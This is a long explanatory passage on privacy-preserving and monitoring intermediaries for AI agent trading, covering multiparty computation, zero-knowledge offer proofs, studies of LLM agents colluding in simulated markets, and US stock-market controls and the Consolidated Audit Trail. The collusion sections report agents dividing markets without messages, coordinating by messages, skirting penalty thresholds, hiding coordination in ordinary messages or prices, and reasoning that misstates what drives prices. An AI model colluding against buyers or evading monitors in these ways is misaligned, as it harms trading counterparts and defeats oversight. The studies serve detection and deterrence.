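In *secure multiparty computation* (MPC), several computers each hold a piece of every input that is meaningless on its own, and they calculate with these pieces. This needs no special chip. Suppose two farmers bid for 700 and 450 tons of a product at a given price, and three servers must compute the total. Each farmer picks two random numbers below 10,000 and chooses a third so that the last four digits of the sum are the bid. Each farmer sends one of these *shares* to each server, which adds the two shares it receives and keeps only the last four digits.

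| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Last four digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer's shares | 2,315 | 8,904 | 9,481 | 700 |
| Second farmer's shares | 6,120 | 1,777 | 2,553 | 450 |
| Server's total | 8,435 | 681 | 2,034 | 1,150 |

When the servers publish their totals, anyone can add them and get 1,150. No server learned either bid, because each share on its own is a random number. With two farmers, each could subtract their own bid from the sum to find the other's, but with a thousand farmers, the sum reveals little about any one farmer's bid.

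*Secure MPC goes live* describes Danish sugar-beet farmers' use of MPC in January 2008 as the technique's first large-scale practical application. Partisia's *World's first commercial use of multi-party computation* explains that the European Union had sharply reduced its support for beet production, and the farmers needed a way to trade their production contracts. Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each possible price. The servers added up supply and demand and found the price at which the two matched.

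Three parties held the shares: Danisco, the company that bought the beets; the growers' association; and the research project that built the system. About 1,200 farmers took part, and the calculation lasted about half an hour. The farmers had reason to hide their bids from Danisco because a bid showed how profitable a contract was to them. Secrecy depended on the three parties not pooling their shares, and the opposing interests of Danisco and the growers made it easier to trust that they wouldn't.

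Servers can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to compare or multiply them, and a language model needs billions of multiplications. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes per token to run a small model this way, so a 100-token message from an agent would take more than eight hours. MPC therefore suits an arbiter that applies a formula, but it is far too slow for conversations between agents.

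### Proving that an offer obeyed a rule

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. A classic example is proving that you know how to colour a graph with three colours so that connected points have different colours. You randomly swap the colours around, commit to the colour of every point, and let the other person choose one connection. You then reveal the colours at its two ends. The other person sees two different, randomly chosen colours and learns nothing about the rest of the colouring.

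You repeat this with new random swaps each time. If the graph has ten connections and your colouring is wrong, each round has at least a 10% chance of exposing you. Your chance of going undetected for 100 rounds is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

The same idea can let a gateway check an encrypted offer. Suppose the buyer's agent encrypts an offer of $780 for the seller, and the company's gateway has to enforce the limit of $800 without reading the offer:

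1. The agent commits to its offer, x, using a type of commitment that allows arithmetic. The gateway can turn it into a commitment to 800 − x without learning x.
2. The agent writes the difference, 20, as a ten-digit binary number (0000010100) and commits to each digit separately.
3. It proves that each digit is 0 or 1 without showing which.
4. The gateway combines the ten commitments, giving the digits their usual binary weights, and checks that they represent the same number as the commitment to 800 − x.

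An offer of $850 would leave −50, which no row of binary digits can represent, so the agent couldn't produce a valid proof. The agent must also prove that the encrypted message contains the same x, or it could send the seller a different offer from the one the gateway checked. Such proofs would let a relay catch bad offers in systems like CoordX, where encryption otherwise prevents even an honest relay from doing so.

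In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, Roy and Singh (2026) do the reverse by having agents show each offer openly and attach a proof that it lies within the principal's hidden limits. Such a proof could replace the grants in Ghosh's protocol, which may reveal a buyer's limit. The proof is of little use unless the principal fixed the limits beforehand, because an agent could otherwise invent limits to suit its offer. Roy and Singh report that creating a proof takes 80 milliseconds on a fast device.

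Before making any offers, their agents also use encrypted computation to check whether the two price ranges overlap, which takes 120 milliseconds. The check returns only "yes" or "no", but a buyer who could repeat it with different limits could halve the range of possible seller limits each time. If the seller's limit is a whole number of dollars up to $1,000, ten checks would reveal it. The check therefore needs the same restriction on repeated attempts as Cognizant's arbiter.

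Proofs are also less useful when the buyer doesn't know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little gasoline, expects a forklift, and gets an elephant. In their enclave, the buyer's agent would have seen that the product was an elephant before paying.

### Trust, speed and evidence after a dispute

| Method | What the parties must trust | Time | Evidence afterwards |
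|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The chip maker, the hardware and the program | Less than 7% extra | A signed record of the program, with hashes of inputs and results |
| Enclave with a model as third party | The same, and the model's judgement | About 11 seconds for a short checked answer, or 41 with a rewrite | The same, with hashes of the model and prompt |
| MPC | That the holders won't pool their shares | Half an hour for the beet auction | The result, and the inputs if the holders keep their shares and agree to combine them |
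| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | 80 milliseconds to create a proof | The proof, which anyone with the right public data can check again |

In Duddu and He's design, signed records show a regulator which model received which inputs and what it produced, without revealing the inputs. If a buyer later claimed to have sent the arbiter a limit of $800, it could reveal the number and let others compare the hashes. As with sealed bids, the hash would need a secret nonce to keep the limit hidden until then.

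Confidential talks leave the least evidence when they fail. Suppose an investor rejects an inventor's idea in the enclave, then launches a similar product a year later. The inventor can show that the program would have deleted the session, but has no transcript to prove what the investor's agent saw. The program could instead keep an encrypted transcript that opens only with both sides' consent or a court's key. That would help settle the dispute, but it would leave a copy of the idea that someone could steal.

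## Monitoring market outcomes for collusion

Most of the intermediaries described so far check one message, offer or deal at a time, so they can miss harms that only show across many deals. If every seller charges $720 for a phone when competition would bring the price down to $650, buyers lose $70 per phone, even if each deal respects both principals' limits. A market operator can notice this from the prices and quantities it already sees, without reading the agents' messages.

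### Worse deals that went unnoticed

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then haggled on Slack, each with a $100 budget, without checking back with them. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

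Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel, which allowed it to compare prices for the same item. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

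Across all 782 deals in the four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but the employees did not seem to notice them. On a fairness scale where 4 was neutral, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction, but there is no sign in the survey that people with the weaker agent felt cheated.

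Checking each deal against a set of rules would not have found the problem either, because selling a bike cheaply breaks no rule. Measuring the disadvantage took hundreds of deals. The estimate for sellers has a standard error of roughly $1.24. With a tenth as many deals, it would be about $3.90, which is larger than the effect itself. Anthropic also knew which model acted for whom and could watch the same item sell up to four times. An ordinary market operator would have to compare similar items and might not know which models the agents used.

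### A market that two firms can divide

The weaker agents in that market lost money without anyone conspiring against them. In *collusion*, supposed competitors coordinate in a way that harms those they trade with. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied a simulated market where this can happen without any communication. Two firms make two products, A and B, and an agent for each firm decides every round how many units of each to produce. The price of a product depends on the total number of units, Q, that the two firms make:

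P = 100 − Q/2.

Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50. Firm 2 has the opposite costs. The agents see recent market data and keep notes for themselves, but they cannot send each other messages. The market runs for 50 rounds, and the agents don't know when it will end.

If the firms compete over product A, firm 1 chooses its output q₁ to maximise

(100 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 40) × q₁,

which gives q₁ = 60 − q₂/2. The same calculation for firm 2 gives q₂ = 50 − q₁/2. Both equations hold when firm 1 makes about 46.7 units and firm 2 about 26.7, and the price is then $63.33. Neither firm can gain by changing its output alone, so economists use this price as the benchmark for competition between two firms. More competitors would push it lower.

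Each firm can raise its profit from $1,444 to $1,800 a round if firm 1 makes only A and firm 2 makes only B. Firm 1's most profitable output is then 60 units of A, which sell for $70 each. Buyers pay more and get fewer units, and their total gain from trade falls by a third.

Firm 1 could earn more for a round by also making some B, but firm 2 might retaliate by returning to A. In a run with GPT-4.1, Lin and colleagues saw the firms divide the market completely, and neither returned to the product it had given up. Buyers gained about 73% of what they would have gained under competition. The agents exchanged no messages, so a proxy that read messages between them would not have detected the division.

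### From market data to penalties

*Institutional AI* adds an intermediary to this market that works from prices, quantities and market shares. It does not edit the agents' decisions, but it can make some of them unprofitable. The system has four parts:

- The **governance graph** lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended", with routes back to "active". A public file contains the graph, the penalties and the rules for applying them, and it stays fixed for the whole run.
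- The **Oracle** turns market data into cases. It is ordinary code, with no language model, and it looks for four patterns: firms change their output in the same direction at once, their outputs stay close together for several rounds, one firm dominates a product, or a firm concentrates on one product.
- The **Controller** applies the penalties. Before it moves a firm to a new state, it checks that the graph allows the move and that any waiting period is over.
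- The **log** records each case, move and penalty, including moves that the Controller refused. The system can add entries but not change old ones.

A warning carries no fine. Fines start at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm must stop producing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Firms that keep to the rules for two rounds can earn credits that reduce their fines. Like the penalties in electronic institutions, these penalties come after the violation.

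Fines deter collusion if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round, and a 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. If each round of market division led to this fine with probability p, dividing the market would stop paying once

p ≥ 356/630 ≈ 0.56.

With a 100% fine, a probability of about 0.20 would be enough. The Controller needs to know a firm's profit to calculate the fine, and the profit reveals the firm's costs. Real competitors might hesitate to share that information with a market operator.

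### Results with and without penalties

*Institutional AI* compares three regimes. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts banned collusion, market division and restricting output, but nobody enforced the ban. The third used the Oracle and the Controller. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played against themselves and each other, making six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime.

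The researchers gave each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The tier depends on how much more each firm specialised and how much more one firm dominated a product than under competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Oracle and Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

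The mean tier was lower with the Oracle and Controller in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. With the ban, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

A written warning may do more in other markets. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices directly. A warning in the prompt lowered their prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered them the most. Garra tested only one model, but the results also suggest that changing incentives works better than a warning alone.

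*Institutional AI* doesn't clearly show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Each round, the agents also received a notice with their status and advice on how to recover it, which included making both products and avoiding specialisation. The tiers measure specialisation, so an agent that followed the advice would have lowered its tier. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The written ban also included an instruction not to specialise and achieved little, so advice alone probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

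### Specialisation without higher prices

The tiers don't account for prices, so they can be too high or too low. The table gives the price and tier for four possible outcomes in the market above. In each case, firm 2 mirrors firm 1 and the two products have the same price.

| Outcome | Firm 1's units of A and B | Price | Each firm's profit | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 and 26.7 | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
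| Market division | 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Specialisation with high output | 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| Joint cut in output | 38 and 22 | $70.00 | $1,580 | 0 |

In the third row, the firms specialise so much that the outcome counts as severe collusion, but buyers pay less than under competition. This case is plausible. *Institutional AI* reports that agents in the first version of the experiments by Lin and colleagues often settled on roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. In Lin and colleagues' later experiments, many models divided the market, but only a few restricted output at buyers' expense.

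In the fourth row, the firms charge as much as if they had divided the market, but they keep their outputs in about the same proportions as under competition. The outcome therefore gets the lowest tier.

The drop in severe cases from 50% to 5.6% is strong evidence that the firms specialised less, but much weaker evidence that buyers paid less. Total profits were 16% lower than with no rules, but some of that difference came from the fines. An operator that wanted to protect buyers would also need to monitor prices and total output.

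### When a high price is innocent

Monitoring prices has its own difficulty, because the competitive price depends on costs and demand. With two firms and this kind of demand, the competitive price of a product is

(100 + firm 1's cost + firm 2's cost) / 3.

At costs of $40 and $50, the formula gives $63.33, so a price of $70 looks suspicious. But $70 would be the competitive price if the firms' costs were actually $50 and $60. It would also be the competitive price if costs were unchanged but demand had grown, so that the formula started from 120 instead of 100. An operator that saw only the price could not tell these cases from collusion. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in distinguishing collusive price changes from responses to demand or remaining capacity. The Oracle had an easier task because the researchers set the costs and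 demand.

Some of the Oracle's other warning signs can also appear without collusion. Two competing firms with equal costs would produce equal amounts, so their outputs would stay close together. A fall in demand could also lead both firms to cut production at the same time. One such sign may not be enough to open a case, but an operator would still have to set the thresholds carefully.

A false accusation is expensive when the penalties are automatic. A firm that competed honestly and earned $1,444 would lose about $500 to the first fine. The advice to make both products could also do harm, because it encourages firm 1 to make units of B for $50 that firm 2 could make for $40.

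The researchers chose thresholds they expected to produce few false accusations, but *Institutional AI* reports no measured rate. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one of these in 81 of the 90 runs. With no rules, only 64 of 90 runs ended in tier 3 or 4, so the system probably intervened in some markets that would never have reached those tiers. An early warning may be reasonable in those markets, but a fine is harder to justify. The Controller was more cautious about suspensions and refused 244 requests because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. Running the Oracle on firms programmed to compete would measure the rate of false accusations directly.

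### Agents that know the rules

The monitoring is visible to the agents in this system, and they see their own status and their rival's every round. The system's purpose is to change their behavior, though it does not modify their code.

Public penalties seem to have worked partly through the agents' experience of them. The average run had nearly five fines, and there would have been few if the threat alone had been enough. The first penalty or warning took effect around the fifth round.

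Agents that know the rules can also learn to stay just inside them. *Institutional AI* acknowledges this risk and recommends testing for loopholes. With the Oracle and Controller, 48% of runs ended in tier 1, and none reached tier 0. Some of those firms may have been competing, while others may have found a level of specialisation that avoided fines, but the tiers do not distinguish between the two.

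Publishing market data may also help firms collude, because a firm that has agreed to keep prices high needs to know whether its partner is cheating. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that unequal access to market data makes collusion harder to sustain, because the agent with less information cannot reliably detect cheating and so cannot credibly threaten to punish it. A market operator might therefore keep detailed data for its own monitoring and show the agents less, although honest firms also use market data to decide how much to produce.

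### An overseer that reads sellers' messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo et al., 2025) tested an intermediary that reads messages and ignores prices. In the simulated market, five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $100 to a buyer and cost a seller $80. Every round, buyers submitted bids and sellers submitted asking prices. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and if a bid was at least as high as the asking price, the two agents traded at the midpoint.

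Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between $80 and $100. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price in that range would balance supply and demand, so a price above $90 is not by itself proof of collusion.

The table gives the results of their three experiments. The last column is a rough estimate, out of 150 possible trades, based on the price and profit figures.

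| Experiment | Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | Sellers can message each other | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messaging | No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Model | All sellers use GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 | 53 |
| Model | Three GPT-4.1 sellers, two Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | $638 | 68 |
| Model | All sellers use Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 | 62 |
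| Pressure | Oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Pressure | Urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Pressure | Oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

In the first experiment, each seller could send one message per round to all the others. Sellers used these messages to encourage each other to hold out for high prices, and their asking prices moved closer together. The average trade price was $2.81 higher than without messages, though the two confidence intervals overlap. The sellers did not profit, because they apparently made far fewer sales. Each missed trade also cost the buyer and seller a combined gain of $20, so a monitor that tracked only prices would have missed much of the harm.

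The second experiment compared models. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more and held out for higher prices, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were more willing to compromise with buyers. The mixed group made the highest average profit, but the differences in price and profit were small compared with the variation between sessions. Both models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the finding that sellers' behaviour can depend on the model.

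In the third experiment, sellers could still send messages, and the researchers added two kinds of pressure. Under *oversight*, another model read the messages every round and scored them for collusion from 1 to 4. The sellers knew about this, and their prompts included a threat that they would lose their trading licence. Once the overseer gave a 4, no seller could send a message longer than five characters for the rest of the session. Under *urgency*, the chief executive told each seller in a message that management was tracking its average sale price and would "decommission" it if its margins were too low.

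Oversight alone lowered the average price from $90.52 to $86.24. Under urgency, it lowered the price only from $96.26 to $96.16. The agents apparently gave more weight to their principals' demands than to the regulator's threat.

The success of oversight alone may also have depended little on reading the messages. The sellers began by colluding openly, and the overseer soon limited their messages to five characters. Their average price ended up close to the $87.71 in the market with no messaging, so closing the channel might have worked equally well. The warning that the sellers received from the start could also explain the result. The experiment did not separately test the effects of reading the messages, limiting their length and warning the sellers.

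### Messages or market data?

Messages can provide evidence that market data cannot, such as which seller proposed a minimum price and which sellers agreed. An intermediary can also read them before anyone trades. But they don't help when firms coordinate without communicating, as in the market Lin and colleagues studied. Agents can also hide coordination in ordinary messages, and *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that they can hide it in prices that look competitive.

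Reading an agent's private reasoning does not solve the problem. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices for 300 rounds and compared their written reasoning with their actions. They measured profits on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%). With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 98% and GPT-5 reached 56%. With three sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 36% and GPT-5 reached 27%.

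Claude wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cooperate, so a reader could have spotted this, but it explained poorly which factors drove the prices. GPT-5 explained those factors most accurately, so an auditor looking for misleading explanations would probably have passed over it. Lee and Park found no reliable relationship between how accurately a model described its pricing and how much it colluded. An intermediary between two companies would rarely see this reasoning, since A2A does not require agents to share it.

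Lee and Park conclude that regulators should rely mainly on audits of prices. These work whichever way the agents coordinate, and ordinary code can run them cheaply. However, they need data from the whole market and may not show which agent is responsible, or even whether the agents coordinated at all. In the auction with urgency, an operator would have noticed prices above $96, but each seller had its own reason to hold out for a high price, because its principal had threatened to shut it down.

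An operator could use market data to find suspicious markets, then read messages only in those markets to establish who did what. This would keep most conversations private and leave far fewer messages to check. But investigators would have to combine the logs of several competitors, unless they had a market-wide record like the one for United States stocks.

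## Pre-trade checks and the audit trail in United States stock markets

The market for United States stocks is probably the largest long-running case of programs exchanging binding offers through compulsory intermediaries. A trading program might send an order to buy 500 shares at up to $30 each, which a computer at an exchange matches with someone else's order to sell. Investors must send their orders through a *broker*, a firm with access to the exchange, and the law requires the broker to check every order before it reaches the exchange. Other intermediaries then record what happened to the order, and neither they nor the broker need to know how the trading program works.

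### What a broker must check

Some brokers used to let customers' programs send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, bypassing the broker's checks. Traders called this "naked access". If a program malfunctioned, the broker might learn of the orders only after they had become trades, and it would owe the money if the customer couldn't pay.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). According to Mondaq, the main financial checks require the broker to stop orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, fall outside set bounds on price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must also check that each order complies with the regulations that apply before a trade. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts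 New Rule* explains that the checks must be automatic and happen before the trade, and that they also apply when the broker trades for itself.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks. A customer that ran its own checks could raise its own credit limit, or switch the checks off to gain a little speed, while the broker carried the risk. The broker can use software from an independent supplier. National Law Review's *SEC (Securities and Exchange Commission) Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5* describes one exception, which lets a broker hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a broker, if that customer is better placed to carry them out and isn't trading for its own account.

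The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. This makes a named person responsible for the software, although few chief executives could inspect it themselves.

### One order over the limit

Suppose a broker lets a customer's program place orders worth up to $10 million a day. The program has already placed orders for $9.6 million and now submits one for 20,000 shares at $30 each, or $600,000.

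1. The order reaches the broker's software, which looks up the customer's limit.
2. The software checks the order by itself. The price is close to the market price, the size is normal, and it isn't a duplicate.
3. The software adds $600,000 to the $9.6 million. The total, $10.2 million, is over the limit.
4. The software rejects the order and notifies the program. Nothing reaches the exchange, so other traders never learn of the order.

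The program could then ask for 13,000 shares, which would bring the total to $9.99 million. In Ligatti and colleagues' terms, the broker's software is a suppression automaton because it drops one action and lets the rest continue.

The broker has to count orders when they arrive, not when they turn into trades. Otherwise, a customer with a $10 million limit could end up with $60 million of stock. A faulty program that had bought nothing yet could send 100 orders of $600,000 in a fraction of a second. Each order would be within the limit, and all 100 might pass before the first completed trade was added to the total.

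Even a perfect pre-trade check covers only the orders sent through one broker. A customer with ten brokers could have ten separate limits, and no broker would see the total.

### What went wrong at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large trading firm, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had updated its order router, a program that breaks customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On that server, incoming orders activated a function that Knight had stopped using years before. A defect prevented this function from detecting when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

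Within 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and sold short about $3.15 billion of other stock.

Most of these small orders probably looked normal one at a time, so a check on price and size would have let them through. The SEC identified other checks that could have limited the damage:

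- Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A simple count would have exposed the fault.
- The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to any software that could stop orders.
- Knight's main risk-monitoring tool displayed positions after the trades had happened, and relied on people to notice a problem.
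- Knight had no adequate procedure for responding to a serious fault. Its staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made them fail too.

The $2 million limit applied to the size of the account's positions. If Knight's unwanted positions had built up at a steady pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight could observe its orders but could not block them automatically. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

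Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the fault had cost.

### Stopping the whole market

A broker's check applies to one order or one customer's total, but a *halt* stops everyone from trading. Under a system called Limit Up/Limit Down, each stock has a band of permitted prices around its recent average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Trading in all stocks normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% leads to another pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

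These halts require no information about who sent an order or whether it was a mistake, so they can interrupt a panic in which every order is within its sender's limit, as they did four times in March 2020. But they also stop traders who have done nothing wrong, and they react only to prices. A market-wide halt would not have stopped Knight, because its mistaken purchases and sales were spread over 154 stocks and barely moved the index.

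### Following an order from firm to firm

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US shares briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. Investigators had no single record of what had happened. They could ask brokers for trading records on SEC forms called "blue sheets", but these covered only completed trades. Exchanges kept more detailed records in different formats.

In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises brokers, to build one record for the whole market. The exchanges and FINRA declared this record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which covers stocks and stock options, complete in July 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that firms must report when they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or complete it.

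An order may pass through several firms, each with its own numbering system. The CAT connects their reports in a "daisy chain". The table shows a simplified example for an order to buy 500 shares.

| Firm | What it reports | Numbers in its report |
|---|---|---|
| Broker A | It took the order from a customer and sent it to broker B | A17, R1 |
| Broker B | It received the order from A and sent it to the exchange | R1, B52, R2 |
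| Exchange | It received the order from B and completed the trade | R2, E90 |

The CAT matches the two reports that contain R1 and the two that contain R2, then gives the whole chain one number. If broker B reported R2 incorrectly, the chain would break there.

Finding and correcting such errors takes days. Firms must report a day's trading by 8 a.m. the next day, and they receive error reports from the CAT by noon. Regulators get the unprocessed data on the second day after the trade, firms send their corrections by the third, and the corrected, linked data are ready on the sixth. The CAT therefore can't stop a bad order, but it helps regulators reconstruct what happened and find patterns that no broker could see.

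One such pattern is *spoofing*, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders it intends to cancel. Suppose a trader places large sell orders through one broker, waits for the price to fall, buys through another broker and cancels the sell orders. Each broker sees only half of the scheme, and the blue sheets leave out the cancelled orders. The CAT contains both halves and can link them to the same customer.

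Only regulatory staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may query CAT data, and only for regulatory work. An exchange can't use the data to study a competitor's business, and private litigants can't use it in a lawsuit. The system logs its users' activity, and in 2026 the SEC asked whether artificial intelligence could help detect misuse.

### Ten times the records

The SEC approved the CAT plan in 2016, with estimates that proved far too low. The table compares them with later figures from the concept release.

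| | Expected in 2016 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 109 trillion (2022), 116 trillion (2023), 154 trillion (2024) |
| Yearly operating cost | $55.8 million | $248 million (first 2025 budget), $188 million (last 2025 budget), $156 million (2026 budget) |

Much of the extra volume came from price quotes. The median number of option quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

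The cost per record fell, however. The original estimates imply about $3.80 per million records. If 2025 had the same volume as 2024, the first budget for 2025 implies about $1.60 per million, and the last about $1.20. A company gateway that logs its agents' decisions would have far fewer records to store. The CAT also has to link records from thousands of sources, and its budget excludes what brokers spend preparing their reports. The SEC was still asking brokers for that figure in 2026.

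Most of the recent savings came from loosening the system's requirements. It now has more time to link orders, keeps older data in cheaper storage, and may delete option market makers' quotes after six months and most other records after three years. An investigator who opens a case four years after a fraud may therefore find that the records have been deleted.

### The dispute over who pays

The exchanges and FINRA own the CAT through a joint company, CAT LLC, and each has one vote. Brokers must report to the system and help pay for it, but they have no vote. Because the owners can pass some of its costs to brokers, they have less reason to keep those costs down. FINRA also objects to the voting rules, because four groups of affiliated exchanges controlled 21 of the 27 votes.

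This dispute reached a federal appeals court, which struck down the SEC's 2023 plan for funding the CAT in July 2025. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, had challenged the plan. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the main reason for the ruling was that the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers. The court did not order the CAT to shut down.

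CAT LLC had no approved funding plan, so it used its reserves. Its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) projected that it would exhaust a reserve of $119 million by the end of September 2026 and be $37 million short by the end of the year. Citadel objected that the reserve came from fees collected under the plan that the court had struck down.

In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary replacement, which lets CAT LLC bill brokers until March 2028. For each trade, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA each pay a third of the fee, and the exchange or FINRA may not charge its third directly to brokers through a new fee. From May to December, each broker's rate is $0.000001 per share (SEC, 2026), or a tenth of a cent for a trade of 1,000 shares. CAT LLC's revised *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) projected about $15 million from all fees that year,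 less than CAT LLC planned to spend on cloud hosting in a single quarter. Opponents have challenged the new plan in court too.

### Can regulators identify traders without storing their names?

Regulators need to know which orders come from the same person, because otherwise the two halves of the spoofing scheme would appear to come from unrelated people. The original plan therefore required the CAT to hold customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers.

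Critics saw this as a threat to privacy because one database would hold details of everyone's trading. A thief could learn who owned what, and an official could look up a political opponent. The American Securities Association argued that collecting personal details also violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. Supporters point out that the data serve a legal duty to police the markets. Corso (2026), in *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*, reports that the exchanges told the SEC there was "no realistic fallback". CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* cites the system's use in a case about an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other investors' orders.

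The SEC has gradually removed the personal details while keeping a way to follow each customer. In 2020, it dropped the requirement to report social security numbers. Brokers now convert each number into a code, and a separate part of the CAT converts that code into a customer ID. The same person should get the same ID at every broker, but a foreign customer who uses different identity documents may get several.

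In February 2025, the SEC also exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and years of birth of individual Americans. As it explained in *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025), a thief could use this information to impersonate a customer and get into their account. The IDs would still work without these details. In January 2026, the SEC made the change permanent, extended it to foreign customers and companies, and allowed CAT LLC to delete the details it already held.

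A regulator who wants a customer's name must now ask the broker, usually through electronic blue sheets, which allow ten business days for an answer. This makes casual snooping harder, but it moves some of the security risk from the CAT to the older blue sheet system. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, warned that one answer could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers.

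The exemptions protect better against identity theft than against government surveillance. An official can still follow all the activity under one customer ID and then request the customer's name. Removing the IDs would address the surveillance concern more fully, but the New York Stock Exchange said it needed them to meet its legal obligations. Some brokers also worried that, without the IDs, regulators would send them many more requests.

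### The proposal of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT. Exchanges, FINRA and brokers would report nearly the same information as before, but to the SEC or a contractor it chose. The SEC would pay for the system with money from Congress. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had contributed to Project 2025, a conservative policy plan that called for abolishing the CAT.

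Under the proposal, the exchanges would no longer decide how much to spend while brokers pay much of the bill. But National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which would probably pass them on to brokers and their customers. Direct government control is also unlikely to reassure people who object to government surveillance, even though the proposed rule would let only authorised regulatory staff see the data.

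The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. In August, when the SEC was still considering the idea, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reported that the changes were unlikely before late 2027. Firms must keep reporting to the existing system until the SEC adopts a new rule.
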